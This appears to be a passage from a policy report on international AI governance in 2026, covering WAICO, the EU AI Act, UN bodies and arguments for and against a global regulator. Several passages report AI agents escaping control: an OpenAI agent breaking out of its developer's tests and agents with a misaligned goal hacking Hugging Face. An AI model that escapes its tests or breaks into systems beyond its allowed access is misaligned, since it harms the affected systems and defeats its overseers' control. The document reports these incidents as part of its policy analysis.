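Ivonne A-Baki, then one of eight candidates to succeed him, went further on 16 September. She called for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A-Baki is an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reports that she warned a third world war would involve AI as well as nuclear weapons, and said humanity was not in control of AI's development.

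The comparison gives little indication of what she would do, since the main nuclear treaty lets five countries keep their weapons. She thinks the United States and China must reach an agreement and that her friendship with Trump would help. She accepted that the Security Council's paralysis is a problem but did not commit to changing which countries have a veto.

*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of Secretary-General is critical for AI governance. The Secretary-General can bring governments together and keep AI on the agenda, but cannot create an agency. A determined advocate of such an agency is also unlikely to get the job easily, because the Security Council recommends the candidate and the United States can veto anyone it dislikes.

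### China

Chinese diplomats have gone further than anyone else toward creating an international organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

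In *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua reports that the organisation (WAICO) will promote international cooperation and global governance, respect the UN Charter, and try to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. The report mentions no power to license companies, inspect data centres, limit training runs or penalise anyone. If the full agreement grants no such powers either, WAICO will be a forum that may also share benefits, and Chinese developers will answer only to the Chinese government.

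The benefits matter to many of the organisation's members. President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the Global South, or developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also promised these countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. That is only 1,000 a year among all of them, but the White House accord offers them none.

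WAICO is outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023. In a UN body, China would have one vote among many, or a veto that the United States also had. In WAICO, China is the host, in Shanghai, and by far the strongest AI power among the founders named so far.

Official Chinese writing about the risks has become more alarming. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.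 But the essay does not commit China to negotiating, and China had not joined the September call.

### The European Union and France

The EU has chosen to write its own binding rules first. Under its AI Act, passed in 2024, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

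The EU does not need American or Chinese consent for this, because the law covers any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer has to comply or give up a market of about 450 million people. The law does not apply to models that developers keep out of Europe, and it exempts military AI.

Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call on behalf of the European Commission, so the Commission evidently considers an international institution compatible with European law. At the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July, the EU's representative stressed the need for credible, independent science and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Brookings. The United States sent a White House adviser, who instead spoke mainly about growth and adoption.

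France prefers to connect national authorities. It organised the Security Council's session on AI on 23 September but was not among the first signatories of the call for an institution. On 9 November it signed a different declaration in Paris with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. The other signatories of that declaration included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, would have companies follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. The signatories would develop common tests and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also state that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The other five governments had also signed the September call, so they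 see no conflict between linking national regulators and exploring a new institution.

### India, Russia and developing countries

India hosted the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and its closing declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk notes that this was close to the Trump administration's position. The declaration is a compromise among its signatories, so it is an imperfect guide to India's own views, but India's absence from the September call also suggests that it prefers a voluntary approach.

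Many other governments have supported light regulation when the United States asked them to. At a meeting in North Carolina in early September, the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which advise governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory agencies. The meeting also produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth. Less than three weeks later, the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, all G20 members, asked for mandatory testing and a possible international institution.

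The Carolina Principles are about regulators inside each country, so the two positions don't quite contradict each other. But together they suggest that governments will sign non-binding texts with very different emphases. Burnham will inherit the Carolina Principles when he takes over the G20.

Russia was a founding member of WAICO, and will give up little by belonging if the organisation has no inspectors. Kozyulin, the scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's academy, thinks a ban would be practically impossible to check. His view fits a government that would rather discuss AI than let foreigners inspect it, but he was speaking for himself, so it is not proof of Russian policy.

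Developing countries mostly want a voice in the rules and access to the technology. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Respondents were self-selected, so the submissions cannot be treated as an opinion survey. Still, the ranking suggests that an agency that offered only restrictions would have trouble recruiting members.

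Some of these countries are backing more than one initiative. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, and two months later he signed the September call. Its signatories, who also include Kenya and South Africa, ask for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

### Two things that governments refuse

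A government can oppose all binding rules for AI developers, or only a central body that would make or enforce them for everyone. In September, Aguirre demanded on behalf of the Future of Life Institute that every country license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Each government could do all of this under its own law, without a central body.

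| Reason for refusal | Does it count against any binding rules? | Does it count against one central body? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Only if foreigners write them | Yes, if the body can give orders inside a country |
| Military advantage | Yes, if they cover armed forces or the largest training runs | Yes, because inspectors might learn secrets |
| Growth | Yes, if they delay useful AI | Weakly, since one set of rules may be cheaper to follow than dozens |
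| Distrust of rivals | Yes, if nobody can check compliance | Only if a rival could control the body |
| Doubt about the UN | No | Only if the body belongs to the UN |
| Disagreement about the risks | Yes | Yes |

### Sovereignty

An international regulator could stop a company from training a model even if voters and legislators in the company's country supported the training, and those voters could not remove the officials responsible. Kratsios's complaint about bureaucracies is most persuasive on this point, and it applies equally to a small country that expects larger ones to run the agency.

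Most countries have little control over frontier AI, because foreign companies decide what to build. When Guterres said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", he was offering those countries more influence than they have now. A government that ratifies a treaty is also using its sovereignty, and it can usually withdraw later. Sovereignty is therefore a good reason to let each country enforce common standards itself, as in aviation, but not a good reason to do without them.

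### Military advantage

AI can help an army find targets, defend networks and plan operations, so a government that accepted limits could end up weaker than one that refused them. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was winning its AI race with China. A country in the lead gives up more than its rivals if everyone stops at once, and inspectors might reveal how it got ahead.

*Opinio Juris* argues that the American pursuit of dominance contributes to an arms race. If China responds to each American advance by trying harder, the United States pays for the race and may be no safer. An AI agent that breaks out of its developer's tests, as an OpenAI agent did in 2026, would also be an unreliable weapon.

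Governments could exempt their armed forces, as the EU has done, but that would not reassure their rivals. It may be easier to start by banning a few military uses that no government needs. Guterres, for example, wants only humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a country could agree to that without falling behind in AI research.

### Growth

Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. This is a serious argument even if AI's economic gains are modest. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so if AI raised it by 1%, a rule that delayed the gain by a year would cost more than $1 trillion. Poor countries that had no role in creating the risk would bear part of that cost.

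The rules in the September call would cost much less than that. Under the same assumptions, a month of testing would cost about $80 billion if it delayed the entire gain, and far less if people could keep using existing models during the tests. Safety rules can also help a technology spread. Guterres argues that people came to trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers accountable.

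Concern for economic growth is a weaker argument against an international body that sets standards than against strict rules, because a company that sells AI in 50 countries would rather pass one recognised test than 50 different ones. The economic case for having no international body depends on national rules staying light, and the EU's AI Act is already an exception.

### Distrust of rivals

If the United States and China both promised to limit AI training, American employees, journalists and courts might expose an American violation, while the Chinese government could more easily hide one. American officials can therefore reasonably fear that the promise would restrict the United States more than China. China also has reason to be suspicious, because American policy openly aims to deny it advanced chips.

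Inspectors could reduce these suspicions, but the US and Chinese governments would each worry about who employed them. Neither is likely to trust a body based in the other's country, for example in Shanghai or California.

The essay in *Qiushi* is some evidence that Chinese leaders might want restraint for their own sake. American officials could test this by proposing something small, such as a shared system for reporting serious incidents. Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI when they met in September, and a limited agreement between the two would not need a global regulator.

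### Doubt about the UN

If an AI agency needed the Security Council's approval to impose penalties, a veto could block them, as Russia's did over Syria. The UN also has to agree on wording that nearly 200 governments can accept, while new AI models appear every few months. Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk firm Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that AI could give the UN one of its most meaningful roles, but that the UN's power is limited.

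These arguments do not count against an international body outside the UN. WAICO needed only 29 governments' signatures. But 29 is about 15% of UN members, and a body that leaves out most countries has a weaker claim to make rules that affect them. The September call is a partial compromise, because it asks UN members to build on what exists without specifying that the new institution should belong to the UN.

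### Disagreement about the risks

Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", and at the General Assembly he compared those who warn of it with people who had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein points out that the UN climate report Trump had in mind did not say that. A better argument for his position starts from the UN's own scientific panel, which described the potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm as slight but real. A government might decide that a slight chance does not justify a powerful new agency whose costs are certain.

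Whether a small risk justifies a precaution depends on how large the harm would be and how much the precaution costs. Governments regulate airliners and nuclear reactors because of accidents that are very unlikely on any given day. If the estimated risk is low, a halt lasting decades might not be justified, but tests before release still could be, because they cost much less. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, thinks that Trump and Guterres both push people to take sides. He would prefer a discussion of which mechanisms actually provide control over powerful systems.

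The administration's actions have been more cautious than Trump's words. The same month he called the threat a hoax, he signed an accord under which companies should check whether their models are aligned and make sure the models do not hack other systems. He and the 20 governments behind the September call therefore agree that somebody should check the models, but they disagree about whether the checks should be compulsory and whether other countries should have any say in them.

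## Would several smaller bodies do better than one agency?

Governments that refuse a single regulator have still set up several smaller international bodies for AI. Scholars call this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no single body in charge. Environmental policy works this way, through hundreds of separate agreements, whereas the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most trade rules.

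### What a central body gains and loses

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew lessons for AI from the history of trade and environmental governance. A central body has more authority. The WTO has so much that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. No environmental organisation has that kind of influence, and environmental policies sometimes contradict each other. From 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to correct this. A similar conflict could arise in AI if one body urged developers to publish their models' weights to help poorer countries while another told them to guard the weights.

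A single agency would also be cheaper to take part in. Between mid-June and late July 2026, a government that wanted to follow international AI policy needed people at the G7 summit in Évian, an American-led meeting in Washington, the UN dialogue in Geneva and a Chinese conference in Shanghai. Brookings covers all four in its review of that summer. Large foreign ministries can staff this many meetings, but small countries and charities often can't.

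A central body can take years to create. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to produce a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations over AI to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more about the technology than governments do.

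A central body can also fail all at once. Lobbyists have to win over only one organisation, and a public failure might discourage governments from trying again. Cihon and colleagues point out that a regime complex would fail in this way only if all its parts failed together, but this assumes the parts can replace each other. Suppose six bodies each have an independent 10% chance of failing. If any one of them could do all the work, the chance of total failure would be one in a million. If each did a different job, the chance that at least one job went undone would be about 47%. The higher figure is the better guide because most existing AI bodies do different jobs.

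Strict rules tend to keep countries from joining. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. Smaller agreements can partly avoid this problem, since a great power may sign one on a narrow subject even if it has refused a comprehensive treaty.

When there are several bodies, states can also take an issue to whichever one suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Rich countries resisted a UN trade body's work on intellectual property and eventually moved the subject to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Forum shopping can produce stronger rules, as when campaigners left a stalled negotiation on landmines and won a ban elsewhere. But the United States led most of the successful cases, so the practice mainly helps powerful states.

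China has founded its own AI forum, WAICO, and the US State Department runs Pax Silica, a partnership on chips, AI and rare earths that had 24 signatories by July 2026. Participants in a Brookings meeting that month feared that the two together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between blocs.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for now, and wanted somebody to monitor whether the bodies contradicted each other, worked together and filled gaps.

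### The case for strengthening what exists

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, called the arrangements of early 2024 a weak regime complex, with many bodies and few links between them. All the G20's members supported fairness in AI, for example, but the EU took this as a reason to ban facial recognition, while China permitted systems that recognise people's ethnicity. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter then worked with UNESCO to put the recommendation into practice.

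Roberts and colleagues would still rather improve these bodies than create a central one. They think a new agency would face the same rivalry between states and institutional gridlock as the existing ones, and would add another overlapping mandate. They also argue that the usual models for such an agency had advantages that an AI body would lack. The IPCC grew out of decades of scientific cooperation, and the IAEA gained substantial powers only after states had agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

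They proposed instead that existing bodies agree on who does what, share information and work towards common goals set by an expert organisation. They doubted that the UN could provide such an organisation soon, so as a stopgap they suggested the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. It would preferably act at the G20's request, so that non-member countries would take its advice seriously.

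Roberts and colleagues take climate policy as their precedent. After the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, governments relied less on a central bargain and encouraged cities, companies and individual countries to act for themselves. This approach works well for problems that shrink as more countries act. Each tonne of carbon a country cuts helps, whatever the others do, and the same is roughly true of measures against AI-enabled fraud. But the approach is poorly suited to preventing superintelligence, because one country that refuses could undo the restraint of all the others. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2024 that few experts had explored how rivalry between states would limit any international institutions for AI.

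### Two assessments of the science

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of general-purpose AI that began at Bletchley. More than 100 experts contributed to its 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed it. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The report has no legal force, but California's rules on reporting AI risks draw on it, and participants in the Brookings meeting said its categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law.

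The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote. But when it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, as Newsday reported.

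The panel publishes annual reports on civilian AI and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It is not allowed to tell governments what to do, but its findings don't need the UN's approval. It also has little money. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*, the Secretary-General has to support both the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources" and voluntary contributions, which must be made public.

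The UN AI panel's independence was hard to negotiate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel worked, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing it, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The UN is itself fragmented, with agencies competing for donors' shrinking contributions, and governments also tried to protect the panel from those agencies.

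The panel works much faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years. Its members wrote a preliminary report in three months, in time for the Geneva meeting in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The faster schedule gives outside experts less time to check the drafts.

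In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. The brief names three conditions that were all present in that incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

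Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. This overlap helps the two groups avoid contradicting each other, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate groups would be.

### Common tests, but no common access

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments agreed to form at the Seoul summit, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The national institutes do most of the work and have the money and staff.

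After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", and the members agreed to concentrate on the science of measurement.

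The network's main product so far is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to good practice completed in July. The guide is mostly for independent evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how to choose tests, keep records, and draw out a model's full abilities. These details matter because two laboratories can give the same model very different scores if one lets it work longer or gives it better tools. A global agency would need the same methods, so this work would be useful whether or not governments create one.

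The guide does not give evaluators the right to examine a model. Each institute has to negotiate access with companies or rely on its own country's law. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the American institute test their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did the same in May 2026. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the US government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licences. The American institute's testing of a model does not give Kenya's institute access to it.

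The United States has stayed in the network despite rejecting global governance. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, promised to continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there (NIST, 2026). The US government evidently finds cooperation on shared measurement acceptable. That is a reason to expect the network to survive, but also to doubt that its members would let it police American companies.

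### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The UN Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. By either count, the Dialogue involved many more countries than the safety institutes' network or the September call for an international institution.

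The meeting's two chairs identified four areas of agreement in their summary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these are that AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging effects, that countries differ greatly in their ability to build and govern it, that human rights and especially children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to these statements, which do not oblige them to do anything.

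Even on human rights, governments agreed less than the summary implies. EJIL: Talk! compared the speeches and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the main group of developing countries did not mention human rights. The governments also made few suggestions about where states could deal with threats to peace and security. The bloggers thought real commitments were possible on only one recurring subject, access to AI technology.

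The dialogue's next session is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It is currently the last session in the dialogue's mandate. The panel has a three-year mandate.

### The OECD and the Council of Europe

The OECD has influenced other organisations by producing texts they can copy. For example, the G20 based its AI principles on those the OECD adopted in 2019. The OECD also has a standard way to classify AI incidents, which helps governments compare reports. Under a voluntary reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process, AI companies describe how they manage risks. Speakers at the Brookings meeting discussed an updated version that uses more sources of data.

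Copying between bodies makes rules more consistent, but it can also spread mistakes. The UN panel's definition of AI follows earlier ones from the OECD and the EU. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that successive versions have made the people who design and build AI less visible, which may make it harder for governments to hold them responsible.

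The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, has gone further by writing a treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. States that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, and must report to each other on what they have done. Roberts and colleagues thought the draft more promising than voluntary principles because it would bind its members. But they warned that Council of Europe treaties tend to come into use slowly, and that countries left out of the drafting have refused to join earlier ones. The treaty also excludes national defence, and it does not limit training or provide for inspections of data centres.

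### The jobs that nobody does

The table compares these bodies with the six jobs that a global AI body might do.

| Body | Scientific consensus | Standards | Inspection | Enforcement | Joint research | Benefit sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | On testing methods | Voluntary guidance | No | No | Some, on testing | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
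| UN panel | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| UN dialogue | No | Discussion only | No | No | No | Discussion only |
| OECD | Some | Voluntary principles | No, companies report on themselves | No | Policy research only | No |
| Council of Europe treaty | No | Binding on states that ratify | No, states report on themselves | Left to each state | No | No |

None of the six can enter a data centre, count chips or examine a company's model without permission, and none can fine a developer or stop a training run. The European Commission can impose fines, but only under EU law.

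Emergencies are another gap. People at the Brookings meeting were already discussing the Hugging Face breach on 23 July, and the UN panel published its brief 60 days later, on 21 September. That was quick for a scientific assessment but would have been too late for a warning, though issuing warnings is not the panel's job. If a similar agent had spread across several countries, no international body would have been responsible for coordinating the response.

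Benefit sharing has prompted many speeches and at least one more institution. In July the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission of about 44 presidents, company heads and UN officials, whose priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The commission may improve internet access, but that falls far short of giving poorer countries a share in frontier AI.

### Steps towards an agency, or a replacement for one?

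People who see these bodies as the beginnings of an agency can point to trade. The WTO brought together a general agreement of 1947 and many narrower ones, though only in 1995. Some of those involved in the UN's work have similar ambitions. Guterres opened the Geneva meeting with a call for a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). ITU (2026) reports that Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, hoped the meeting would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. In its September brief, the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the UN's term for states protecting each other. The September call for an international institution came out on the same day.

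The founding documents are less encouraging. CADE reports that an earlier draft of the 2025 resolution mentioned a further General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and that the mention proved contentious. The chairs of the Geneva meeting described the UN as a "convening platform" that could make existing initiatives fit together better. One speaker at the Brookings meeting likewise thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. Most people there expected little of substance from the UN unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific.

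Officials' hopes are weaker evidence than what governments have allowed these bodies to do. None of the six has gained any power to inspect or punish since it began. The institutes' network, one of the few bodies in which the United States is still active, has narrowed its aims. On this evidence, the bodies do not yet look like steps towards an inspectorate, but they are very young. The UN panel first met in March 2026, and the IAEA took decades to acquire its present powers.

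The existing bodies have not replaced the kind of agency that OpenAI's founders wanted in 2023, because none of them does its main work, which is inspection. A government that opposes an inspectorate therefore can't fairly argue that they make one unnecessary. The existing bodies come much closer to replacing the agency that Chesterman and Hall proposed, which would provide shared evidence, common tests and help for national regulators. Combining that work in one agency might save money and make it easier for small countries to take part, but it would not close the largest gaps.

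At the New York meeting in May 2027, governments must decide whether to continue the dialogue. If they renew it with the same mandate, it will remain a forum for discussion. The case for seeing it as a first step will be much stronger if they also let it negotiate minimum requirements, as Guterres has asked them to.
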